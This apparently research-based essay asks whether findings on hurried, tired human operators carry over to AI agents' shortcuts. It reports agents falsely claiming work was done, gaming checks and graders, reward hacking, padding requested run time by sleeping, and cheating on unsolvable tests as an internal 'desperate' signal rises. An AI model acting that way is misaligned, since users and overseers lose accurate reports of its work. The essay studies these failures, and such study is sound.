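# Human time pressure and the sources of AI agents' shortcuts

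## What is the comparison between hurried operators and AI agents, and what is said to be wrong with it?

In safety research, an operator is someone who runs or supervises a process, such as a pilot, a nurse or a control-room worker. Operators sometimes skip checks when they are short of time, overloaded or tired. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, also skip checks, and some report work as finished when it is not. This resemblance suggests that findings about hurried people from safety research might also apply to agents. A common objection is that software feels neither hurry nor tiredness, so its shortcuts must have other causes.

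*Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) describes a general practitioner who reads only the headings of CT scan results, although general practitioners should read the full text. The heading of one patient's result gave the main finding on the suspected cancer but left out incidental findings that also called for action, because the hospital staff had agreed to write headings that way. The doctor said that reading only the headings normally works and frees time for other patients and for the unexpected.

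The second case, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), concerns a plugin, an add-on to a larger program, that hung when it started. A coding agent rebuilt the plugin and ran one stand-alone test, which passed in 19 milliseconds. The test used a mock client, a dummy that stands in for the real program, so it never touched the services the plugin had to work with. The agent then reported that the plugin should "start normally" and would not hang, but it hung when the user immediately tried it.

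The doctor and the agent both did some real work and then relied on an easily checked sign that all was well. The doctor could explain the habit, but the log of what the agent ran is not enough to establish why it stopped there.

### The efficiency–thoroughness trade-off

The best-known account of habits like the doctor's is the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's book *The ETTO Principle* (2009), whose initials stand for efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. In slides of the same title, Hollnagel (2013) defines it as the trade-off that people and organisations practically always make between the resources they spend on preparing an activity and on doing it. Thoroughness is "time to think", which includes recognising the situation, choosing and planning, while efficiency is "time to do". Too much thoroughness can leave too little time to act, and too much efficiency leads to actions that are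 badly prepared or wrong. Nobody can maximise both, and an activity with almost none of either will probably fail.

Hounsgaard, who has worked with Hollnagel since 2011, lists the resources as time, materials, money, manpower, psychological effort (workload) and physical effort (fatigue). On the usual view, an AI agent has neither of the last two, but the other four are not feelings.

"Workload" can mean the amount of work or felt workload, the strain of having much to do in little time. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, retells a case in which the two are easy to confuse. An oncologist first saw a farmer with suspected stomach cancer on a day with 35 other patients, and scheduled chemotherapy before the final pathology report had arrived. The report gave a different diagnosis, lymphoma, in small type on its second page. Nobody noticed, and the farmer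 died after five months of the wrong treatment. The explanation includes the amount of work that day, a conference the oncologist was about to attend, the farmer's wish to be ready for the hay season, and the layout of a form, but not how strained the oncologist felt.

Hollnagel collected seventeen everyday sayings that signal a trade-off in favour of efficiency, such as "It looks fine", "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" and "It will be checked later by someone else". Hollnagel's thesis in the book is that giving up some thoroughness for efficiency is normal and that the same adjustments produce both successes and accidents, so the sayings are not treated as excuses. In one of the 2013 examples, an air traffic controller who greets a pilot informally and shortens the standard wording saves about 1.7 seconds. At 50 arrivals an hour, with about 14 transmissions each, saving even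 one second per transmission frees about 11 minutes in every hour.

### When a check is worth making

A small piece of arithmetic makes the trade-off more exact. Let *p* be the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* the cost of checking. Then the check is worth making if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.05 and *L* is 100, so the expected gain from the check is 5. The check is worth doing if *c* is 2 but not if *c* is 6, even though the error is equally likely and equally bad in both cases. Time pressure can be read as a rise in *c*, since spending ten minutes on a scan report keeps more patients waiting when the waiting room is full.

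Most of Hollnagel's sayings fit into this sum. Someone who says that a thing normally works, or that a colleague has already looked at it, is giving a reason to think *p* is small. Saying that it does not really matter is a claim about *L*, and saying that another way is quicker is a claim about *c*. A few sayings do not fit, such as the one that amounts to "this is how we do it here", which involves no weighing.

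People can also get this calculation badly wrong when they aren't in a hurry. Hollnagel's slides quote a 1931 textbook on a circular-saw operator who lost a thumb pushing boards past the blade by hand instead of with the push stick provided. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, over 1,500 times, without injury. (A push stick is a precaution and not a check, but the arithmetic is the same.) With hindsight, one might put *p* at around 1 in 1,500. If using the stick takes five seconds a cut, using it 1,500 times takes about two hours, and a thumb is worth more than two hours. But the day before the accident, the operator had made some 1,500 cuts without injury. Estimating *p* from that record alone gives zero, and if *p* is zero, no precaution is worth the time it takes.

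The rule does not refer to feelings. Strain might be part of *c*, if checking is more unpleasant for a tired person, or it might distort someone's estimate of *p* or *L*, which is a question for experiments on hurried and tired people. The rule applies equally well to a system that has costs but no feelings, which is much of why the comparison with AI agents is tempting.

### Agents and their shortcuts

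An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and takes in the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by this loop. The software around the model, called the harness, passes tool results to the model, sets its limits and manages its history. *SIA* (2026) counts as harness every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output.

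Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and providers limit and bill use by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can consider at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that an agent running in a loop keeps generating data that could matter for its next step. Long tasks strain the context window because only part of that data fits.

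Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely if it scores well on a reward signal. For coding agents, a program can supply the signal, for example by checking whether the generated code passes its tests (Tang, Chen and colleagues, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) describes it as optimising a proxy while failing at the intended task.

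A shortcut, whether a person or an AI agent takes it, is any departure from the full or permitted way of doing a task that still lets the task count as done. This section distinguishes two kinds, "skipped steps" and "gamed checks", which are working labels rather than established terms. A skipped step leaves out work or a check to save time or effort. A gamed check makes the result pass a test or a grader without doing what was asked, and it need not save any effort.

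The doctor's reading habit and the plugin test are both examples of skipped steps. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, gives another. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required outputs on both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, shows GPT-5.4 mini editing a code base before running any test to see whether it needed a fix. The code didn't need one, so the effort the agent saved by skipping the test was soon lost to writing and submitting an unnecessary change.

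An agent that rewrites a failing test until it passes has gamed a check. The clearest sign that gaming can take extra work is Qwen-AgentWorld, a system mentioned by Yang and colleagues in which a model learns to predict what an agent's tools will return. During training, the model began adding assurances of success to its predictions. A judging model scored these predictions higher, although they were no more accurate. Shortage of time is a natural explanation for skipping a step, but an odd explanation for adding text.

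The labels can overlap. The claim about the plugin hid a skipped step. If a grader gives credit for a confident closing statement, making that claim is also a way to game the grader.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). They separately sorted 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn. In 69% the agent had overstated its success, and in 56 claims, as in the plugin example, it had treated an intermediate result as proof that the thing worked. Not every such claim hides a shortcut, though. For example, an agent that miscounts the files it has created has made a mistake that saved it no work.

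Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions and 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6% of the episodes, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of problems fell. The rise is not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone, so some of it may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where inaccurate reports are more common. The study counts only problems that developers noticed and complained about.

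Agents do not always lean towards efficiency, either. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) says that many agents, when uncertain, default to gathering as much context as they can and trying to rule out every risk, even when the task is only to find and replace a word. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) reports a negative correlation (−0.42) between how well coding agents understood a code base and how efficiently they worked. Agents that read everything first understood 1–2% more but were 5–6% less efficient. Agents differ in how they settle this trade-off, which is much like Hollnagel's.

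The rule for checks also applies to agents, though not entirely as one would expect. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one, and graded every request with hidden tests. Agents tended to declare a request done once their own tests passed. In a sample of 600 submissions from five models, running the project's full set of tests was not associated with fewer failures (odds ratio 1.44, 95% interval 0.90 to 2.29). Agents had skipped the full set in 15% of the failed submissions and 20% of the accepted ones.

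For this check, *p* may be small, probably because a project's existing tests cover little of a feature that is only now being added. The comparison is observational, and harder requests may have prompted more testing. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, but the agent submitted without acting on it, so the check did not help.

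*L* is substantial. In the same experiment, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time (the median was under 6 minutes). This loss falls mainly on the user, much as the loss from an unread scan report falls on the patient rather than the doctor who saved time. The agent takes it into account only as far as its training or instructions have led it to.

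### The objection, step by step

According to Hollnagel's 2009 book, the trade-off is characteristic of people, because they are flexible and intelligent, and therefore also of organisations. Machines make it only if someone has designed or programmed it into them, and they then use algorithms rather than the rules of thumb people use.

Parts of an AI agent match this description well. A harness that stops the model after a fixed number of tokens makes an algorithmic trade-off that a programmer chose. The model itself is harder to classify, because training, rather than a line of code, shaped when it stops testing. The strategies in *LoCoBench-Agent*, such as searching first and reading only what looks relevant, are effectively rules of thumb. One can stretch "designed" to cover training, but the contrast between algorithm and rule of thumb is then much less useful than it was for the machines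 of 2009.

An opinion piece in HindSight (2021), a magazine on air traffic safety, argues that people, unlike machines, are aware of what they are doing and can imagine what may come of it. This is a broader claim than that AI agents lack time pressure.

The version of the objection that matters most here is about pressure. It has four steps:

1. Human shortcuts come from felt pressure and fatigue.
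2. AI agents feel neither.
3. So agents' shortcuts come from elsewhere.
4. So the comparison with human operators misleads.

Step 1 holds only if time pressure and fatigue always lead people to cut corners through feelings. The cases above give some reason to doubt this. The doctor mentioned a habit that works and having time for other patients. In another of Hounsgaard's examples, physicians at a spine centre did not look at the scans before admission, and one reason they gave was a target of assessing all referrals the same day. People's stated reasons are weak evidence of their real ones, but if even some human shortcuts come from targets and habits, step 1 is too strong.

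Step 2 may be true, but it leaves open whether agents have an internal state that works like pressure or fatigue, changing with the demands of the task and making shortcuts more likely, whether or not they feel it. If they do, the objection is much weaker, even if step 2 is literally true.

Step 3 follows from step 2 only in the narrow sense that a feeling that does not exist cannot cause anything. It does not specify a cause. The candidates are reward for finishing the task, limits on tokens and money, a context window that fills up, and habits copied from human text. Those habits might also explain why agents cut corners when told of a deadline. Each candidate needs its own evidence, and some may not count as "elsewhere", since people also work under budgets and get rewarded for finishing.

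The argument's logic is weakest at step 4. It needs the extra premise that a comparison is useful only if the causes on both sides are the same, which is doubtful. Cuadron and Gupta found that a single outside message that verification had failed, with one round of repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59% on average. The message helped without anyone needing to know why the agents had missed their mistakes, just as a second reader of scan reports would help whether the first was tired, busy or used to reading headings. Each part of the comparison therefore has to be judged separately. Hollnagel's principle also covers organisations, so it was never only about creatures that feel.

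## How do time pressure and fatigue lead people to cut corners, and which of these routes need a feeling?

The objection to comparing agents with operators rests on the claim that human shortcuts come from felt pressure and fatigue. An ideal test would remove the strain, keep the deadline and workload the same, and see whether people still cut corners. This is hard to do with people, but there is indirect evidence. Researchers have simulated decisions under a limit without human participants, given people a reason to cheat and plenty of time to be honest, and compared workplaces with similar workloads but different rules.

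### Too little time for every step

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, broke down ways of choosing into elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and measured effort by counting the operations. The most thorough method they considered is the weighted additive rule. It scores each option by multiplying the value of every attribute by the attribute's importance and adding up the results, then picks the option with the highest score. Elimination by aspects, a well-known shortcut, starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and moves on to the next attribute until one option is left.

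They ran ten such rules on computer-generated problems, some of them with a cap of 50, 100 or 150 operations. The weighted additive rule needs about 28 operations to choose between two options with two attributes, but about 400 for eight options with eight attributes, so a cap of 50 often stops it early. They scored each rule by

(*V*(rule) − *V*(random)) / (*V*(full) − *V*(random)),

where *V* is the weighted value of the option chosen by the rule, by a random pick, or by the weighted additive rule with no cap. A score of 1 is as good as the full method, and a score of 0 is no better than chance.

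In one type of problem, the cap of 50 operations reduced the weighted additive rule's score from 1 to about 0.2. The score for elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. The weighted additive rule evaluates options one at a time, so it may run out of operations before reaching the best one. Elimination by aspects briefly checks every option early on.

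This simulation, which did not involve stress, shows that someone who cared only about accuracy would have a good reason to drop the thorough method when time is short, though it does not show how people choose.

Payne and colleagues then tested sixteen students, who chose one gamble from each set of four and could win up to $9.99. The screen hid each payoff and probability behind a box, which opened only while the mouse pointed at it, so the computer could record what each student looked at and for how long. Half of the problems had a 15-second limit. Another ten students did the same task with a 25-second limit.

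| | No limit → 15 seconds | No limit → 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per problem | 35.0 → 16.7 | 37.3 → 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| Share of looking time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% → 40% | 31% → 33% (borderline) |
| Shift towards comparing all options on one attribute at a time | Slight (borderline) | None |

Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter out less important information, and change their strategy only if that is not enough. This is a hypothesis drawn from two small groups, and the evidence for the last stage is the weakest. The 15-second limit reduced students' accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48, but almost all of the loss came in the first half of the session, which suggests that by the second half they had learned which shortcuts worked.

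Some of this needs no feeling. Without a limit, the students looked at 35 boxes for about two thirds of a second each, or roughly 23 seconds in total. That doesn't fit into 15 seconds, so even a calm person would have to speed up or leave something out. But with the limit, the boxes were open for only 8.1 seconds on average. Moving the mouse between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so the students must have spent most of the remaining time thinking or left it unused by stopping early. They may therefore have skipped more than the limit required, and strain could be part of the reason.

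Time pressure can come from the cost of delay as well as from a deadline, as it did in the experiments reported in *When time is money*. People generally adapted to this pressure too, but their expected payoff was lower when they aimed to be accurate than when they aimed to save effort, because the time they spent being thorough cost more than the better choice was worth.

### Tiredness over a shift

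The best evidence that fatigue leads people to cut corners comes from hospitals. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) analysed how often 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals cleaned their hands when they were supposed to, across more than 13.7 million occasions. They estimate that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points from the beginning to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. The fall was larger when the work was more intense.

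Dai and colleagues also found that compliance was higher after a longer break between shifts, and that both the decline within a shift and the recovery after a break were larger for people who had worked more hours in the preceding week. Fatigue would explain these findings, while one other possible cause of the decline, having more to finish before going home, would not. Knowledge at Wharton's *When taking a break could mean life or death*, an article from the business school where two of the researchers worked, also attributes the decline to fatigue that builds up within a day.

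Fatigue is not quite the same as feeling tired. After ten hours of work, a nurse might skip handwashing because it feels like too much trouble, and that shortcut works through a feeling. But the nurse might also forget, because attention gets worse after long work whether or not one notices. Data on hours worked and breaks taken cannot distinguish these two cases. This route clearly needs some state that builds up with work and fades with rest, but it's less clear that the person has to feel it.

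According to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary of the study on a US patient-safety site, average compliance fell from about 43% in the first hour of a 12-hour shift to about 35% in the last. Staff therefore missed about 57 of every 100 occasions in the first hour and 65 in the last, so the decline during the shift accounts for only about 8 of those 65 misses. Some people arrive at work already tired, so some of the other 57 also involve fatigue, but most of the non-compliance was present before the shift could have tired anyone.

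### What the feeling of effort might be for

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes that mental fatigue comes from weighing a task against its alternatives, rather than from a resource running down, as is usually thought. Some mental functions, such as working memory and the deliberate control of attention, can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up others. The value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost of continuing. On this account, people experience that cost as a feeling of effort, which makes them want to switch to something more worthwhile.

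Felt effort would be a running estimate of part of *c*, the cost of checking in the rule for when a check is worth making. Someone who skips a check because it feels like too much effort is acting on a feeling, but that feeling carries information about the situation.

The main objection to this theory is that hard tasks seem to feel hard even when there is nothing better to do. Multiplying two four-digit numbers feels like an effort even to someone alone in an empty room, with no obvious alternative to give up. A defender can reply that the mind always has something else to do, such as daydreaming. But the theory becomes very hard to test if any feeling of effort can be explained by an alternative that nobody has measured.

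The hand-hygiene results do not show which account is right. An effect of total hours worked over the past week looks more like something that wears down and recovers. The opportunity-cost account can explain this effect only if rest also becomes more valuable the longer people go without it. That is plausible, but it makes the two accounts hard to tell apart.

### Backlogs that lower the standard

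When more work arrives than people can handle, they can work longer or spend less time on each case. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, built a mathematical model of this choice and fitted it to a consumer lending centre at a large UK bank, using interviews, observations and the bank's records. They found that a temporary rise in demand could permanently lower the standard of service.

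A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

1. Ten clerks work 40 hours a week and spend an hour on each loan application, so they handle 400 applications a week.
2. Applications rise to 500. At an hour each, they would take 500 hours, and the clerks have 400.
3. The clerks cut the time per application to 48 minutes. The backlog stops growing.
4. Managers come to see 48 minutes as the normal time. By that standard, ten clerks are enough for 500 applications, so nobody hires an eleventh.
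5. Applications fall back to 400. At 48 minutes each, they take 320 hours, so managers do not replace two clerks who leave.
6. The remaining eight clerks have exactly 48 minutes for each application. To go back to an hour, the bank would have to hire, but its own figures show no shortage of staff.

These steps contain two feedback loops. In step 3, cutting corners relieves the pressure that caused it, so it works well in the short run. In steps 4 to 6, the lower standard makes the office seem adequately staffed, which keeps the standard low. Oliva and Sterman argue that services are especially prone to this because their quality is hard to measure and their capacity consists mostly of people's time.

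Strain may well play a part in step 3, since clerks facing a growing pile of applications probably feel hurried. But they could equally be following an instruction to process 50 applications a week each. The later steps don't depend on how anyone feels. By step 6 the extra work has gone and the clerks may be relaxed, but they still spend 48 minutes on each application. The model's equations contain no feelings, though an equation that links workload to time per order might stand in for the stress of real clerks. So the model shows that a backlog can lower standards without strain, but it doesn't show that the bank's staff felt none.

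People under strain do not always cut corners, because they can work longer instead. Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing challenges and trade-offs in healthcare work using the pressures diagram*, analysed 88.5 hours of observation at a large London teaching hospital. They identified 246 occasions when staff were under pressure and recorded whether staff dealt with the pressure or put something else first. Staff put something else ahead of keeping their own workload manageable in 77% of cases (47 of 61), and ahead of personal needs, such as meals and going home on time, in 74% (14 of 19). They put something else ahead of keeping to time and budget in only 14% (8 of 56).

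Staff mostly bore the pressure themselves. One manager, for example, stayed two hours after a shift to help on a busy ward. Still, quality and safety suffered in nearly half of cases (30 of 62). In one of these, a nurse drew up several patients' medicines at once and did not label them. The exact percentages do not mean much because they depend on how the researchers coded field notes from one hospital, but the gap between 77% and 14% is wide.

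### Falling just short of a target

All the shortcuts so far save time. People also falsely claim to have reached a target, even when they have plenty of time. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds of a puzzle in which they made words from seven letters. One group was told only to do their best. Another had a goal of nine words per round but earned nothing extra for reaching it. A third had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it. The goal was hard, since only about one in ten people in a pilot study had reached it.

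The students then checked their own answers with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They had at least 25 minutes for this, and the experimenters left the room. The students put their workbooks and reports in separate sealed boxes, so they had reason to think that nobody could compare the two, but the researchers could match them using a unique set of letters in a final round.

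About 10% of the do-your-best group overstated their results at least once, compared with 23% of the unpaid-goal group and 30% of the paid-goal group. False claims were most common when students missed the goal of nine by one word. In rounds with eight valid words, the do-your-best group claimed nine in 15% of cases (4 of 27), the unpaid-goal group in 34% (10 of 29) and the paid-goal group in 48% (16 of 33).

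Some of these claims could be honest mistakes. Someone who wrote down nine words, one of them invalid, might not notice that only eight counted. Such mistakes could happen in any group, so the do-your-best group gives a rough idea of how common they were. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that careless people should understate their results as often as they overstate them, but overstatements were clearly more common in the groups with a goal. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that money adds to the effect of having a target.

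The students were not rushed when they made the false reports, so haste cannot explain them, though the one-minute limit is part of why so many had missed the goal. A different feeling may be involved. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people get satisfaction from claiming success and find it painful to admit failure, especially a narrow one. They did not measure either feeling, but it is hard to see what else an anonymous student with an unpaid goal had to gain. For students with a paid goal, the money is a sufficient reason by itself.

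*Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on goals and cheating, argues that the wish for rewards is an incomplete explanation. It also examines commitment to the goal and moral disengagement, the ways people talk themselves out of their own moral standards. The word-puzzle experiment offers little support for the role of commitment, since students who overstated their results had been no more committed to the goal than those who did not. It does contain a hint of self-justification. Students with a paid goal could have kept unearned money without claiming a success, but only one took a dollar more than they had claimed. The rest of the unearned money went to students who had first reported a success.

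Targets can also lead people to do more work than they should. In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears set difficult targets for the service advisers in its car workshops. As Schweitzer and colleagues recount, California regulators found that the workshops had made unnecessary repairs 90% of the time. An unnecessary repair takes longer than no repair, so the targets explain these repairs better than haste or tiredness does.

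### Does haste itself make people dishonest?

Some psychologists have argued that people's first impulse is to lie when they gain from it, and that honesty takes time. In *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) asked people to roll a die in private and paid them based on the number they reported. Nobody can tell whether a single report is a lie, but a large group's honest reports should average 3.5. People who had to answer within seconds reported higher numbers than people who could take their time. In the experiment where people rolled only once, and so had no later, higher roll to use as an excuse, only the hurried group appeared to lie.

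*Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues, 2020) repeated the single-roll experiment twice, with the methods and analysis publicly registered in advance. Time pressure did not make people report higher numbers in either replication. The original result may have been luck. The average roll in a group of 40 honest people has a standard error of about 0.27, so two such groups will quite often differ by 0.4 or more by chance.

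The claim that haste by itself makes people lie is weak, because preregistered replications failed to reproduce the original experiment and deserve more weight than it does. They don't affect the evidence that haste makes people leave things out, so on present evidence a shortage of time is still a good explanation for skipped steps. False claims of success seem to have more to do with targets.

### Habits and local rules

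*Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines* (Grant and Guthrie, 2017) applies Hollnagel's principle to how eight general practices in Scotland and England handled prescription requests, using 1,787 hours of observation and 62 interviews. Patients often ask for medicines without seeing a doctor. When they asked for "repeats", which a doctor had already authorised, receptionists in every practice could print the prescriptions for a doctor to sign. The practices differed most in how they handled the other requests.

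Practices 2 and 7 were both in deprived urban areas, and each had about 9,000 patients, about 2,000 requests a week, and similar numbers of doctors and receptionists. In Practice 2, receptionists could issue only authorised repeats, and a doctor reviewed everything else. In Practice 7, an experienced secretary could issue and amend a wide range of prescriptions with very little oversight from a doctor. The researcher once saw her change a nursing-home patient's dose of a dementia drug from 10mg to 20mg. Doctors had already authorised the change, but she had delayed it to keep the patient's monthly prescriptions in step.

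Workload alone would not predict such a large difference in checking between these two practices. The comparison is imperfect, because all the doctors in Practice 7 worked part-time and two practices with the same number of requests may not be equally stressed. But once a practice has a rule about who checks what, staff presumably follow it on quiet days as well as busy ones, and new receptionists learn it as the normal way of working.

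Workload still helps explain where such rules come from. Most of the practices that put speed first said they had no choice, because they served older or poorer patients with greater needs. A doctor in Practice 8, which let receptionists issue a few extra items such as dressings, said that printing a prescription might take only three minutes but that the minutes add up over a day. In Practice 4, which had only about 700 requests a week, the doctors considered letting the receptionist re-authorise a list of harmless items but decided against it. One doctor wondered whether they were being "a bit untrusting or inflexible".

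Grant and Guthrie are cautious about calling Practice 7 careless. They thought that relying on receptionists was riskier overall, but also that fast processing protects patients by getting them their medicines on time, and that every hour a doctor spends on prescriptions takes time from other care. They did not measure how many errors each practice made.

Everyone in a group can depart from a procedure without agreeing to do so. At the spine centre that Hounsgaard describes, doctors were supposed to mark referrals as either "urgent" or "normal". Six doctors had each started to use extra grades, such as "urgent +" and "urgent ++", and each believed the other five were following the procedure. The extra grades did not save work, so they were not a shortcut, but shortcuts could spread unnoticed in the same way.

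### What is left of the first premise

Felt strain is one source of human shortcuts, and fatigue, felt or not, is probably another, based on the hand-hygiene study. But a deadline can make it impossible to do every step, a backlog can lower a standard that stays low after the backlog clears, paying people to meet a target can reward false reports, and a local rule can remove a check on calm days as well as busy ones. None of these four routes requires anyone to feel hurried or tired, so felt pressure and fatigue don't explain all human shortcuts. Nobody has measured what share of shortcuts each route accounts for.

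## Do AI agents have anything that works like pressure or fatigue?

The second premise of the objection is that AI agents feel neither pressure nor fatigue. Nobody knows how to test directly whether a model feels anything, but researchers can look for an internal state that works like either one.

Three claims about an agent that keeps failing at a task are easy to confuse. The first is that something inside the model represents the failure. The second is that this internal state acts like pressure, building up as the task goes wrong and making shortcuts more likely. The third is that the model feels this pressure. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

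### Why a model does not wear out

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and do not change in an ordinary run. To produce each token, whether the first or the ten-thousandth, the model applies these weights in the same sequence of layers to the text in its context. A longer text takes more arithmetic, but no part of the model needs rest.

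A new run also starts from the same weights, and it carries nothing over from the previous run unless the harness gives it text, such as a summary of earlier work. The caregivers in the hand-hygiene study, by contrast, seemed to carry fatigue from one shift to the next.

If a harness gives a fresh copy of a model the complete text of a ten-hour run, the copy is in the same position as the one that did the work, apart from the randomness in how models pick each token. By contrast, a nurse who takes over from a tired colleague does not become tired by reading the colleague's notes.

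This argument rules out fatigue that builds up in the machinery, but not a state that the model computes afresh from the text. The model's internal activity can differ between a transcript with twenty failed attempts and one with none. Agents may also do worse as their context gets longer, but the cause would be the text rather than the hours of work.

### Whether models know how long they have worked

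Time pressure requires some information about time. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model receives tokens, not seconds. Writing the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and nothing in the prompt shows which.

Garikaparthi asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them, and then timed the work. GPT-5's median estimate was about 6 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Estimates from two smaller models had no significant correlation with the real durations. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds and, in a test with tools, 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned how long tasks take people but have no measure of their own speed.

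Models can still infer some durations from text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. The prompt explained that the same model had written both at a constant speed. The models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases, mostly by comparing the lengths of the replies. This method cannot measure waiting, because a model does no computation between messages, so it can't distinguish ten seconds from ten hours unless the text contains a clue. Models also shortened their answers when a user mentioned being in a hurry, so text can convey urgency without a clock.

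Timestamps help agents only modestly in judging when information may be out of date. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), users asked agents about things that might have changed since the agents last looked them up, such as a stock price, and human judges decided whether the agents should look again. Without timestamps, the agents' choices matched the judges' about as often as random guesses would, and adding timestamps brought no model above 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

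Some newer agents are much better at keeping time if they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only about twice as long.

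The agents also had to estimate how long finished runs had taken. Removing the time information from the transcripts made GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error five times as large and Astra's two and a half times as large. Replaying the transcripts with this information intact left the estimates largely unchanged, which is consistent with the agents reading the time from the text.

An agent can keep time well without treating time as scarce. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then explicitly slept. This is close to gaming a check, since the run lasts as long as the user asked but part of the work is missing. A shortage of time cannot explain it, because these agents had time left.

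### Offering a model money

Economists often study effort by paying people to do tedious tasks, because trying harder is unpleasant and people may need a reason to do it. In *Artificial Effort*, a University of Bergamo working paper, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models, 20 times each. In one, the model had to count the zeros in a table of 150 digits. Some prompts offered pay for each correct answer, and some asked the model to act like a human participant. Neither made a detectable difference to accuracy.

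If effort is no burden to a model, the money has nothing to compensate for, so this result fits the second premise. It also has other possible explanations. Nobody actually paid the models, and they may have treated the offer as empty. The researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, so a model had little room to work harder. With a neutral prompt, the models averaged 100% on addition, where they could not improve, but only 27% on counting zeros and 25% on small sudokus, so a ceiling on accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

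Each attempt was a separate request, so the experiment could not detect a decline over a long session. The models also did not receive repeated reports of failure. The study is therefore evidence about whether effort has any downside for a model, but it has little bearing on whether a model behaves differently under strain.

### A direction built from ordinary stories

Evidence for something like strain comes from measurements inside models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. They can measure how far the activations lie along that direction. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs, then observe how its behaviour changes.

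Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories about characters with particular emotions. On a coding task that the model could not solve honestly, activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the text.

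Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a run in which a broken tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times to work around the problem, writing "This is getting desperate" in one code comment, while activity along the "desperate" direction gradually rose.

One could object that stories about desperate people put the human emotion into the measurement from the start. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tried to avoid this by building a direction from stories about work:

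1. They had three models write short passages about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, sewing a garment and recovering data from a damaged backup. In some passages the task was going well and in others it was going badly.
2. The instructions banned any mention of feelings and any statement about how the task was going. A reader had to work that out from details such as a repair that broke something else. None of the passages was about cheating.
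3. For each model, they averaged the activations over each set of passages and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = mean(going badly) − mean(going well).

4. They removed the parts of *v* that also varied a lot across neutral conversations, since those parts probably had nothing to do with progress.

They call the resulting direction "task badness", though the name may be slightly too narrow. The brief for the going-badly passages, unlike the one for the going-well passages, also specified that time or resources were limited, so the direction may reflect some scarcity as well as failure.

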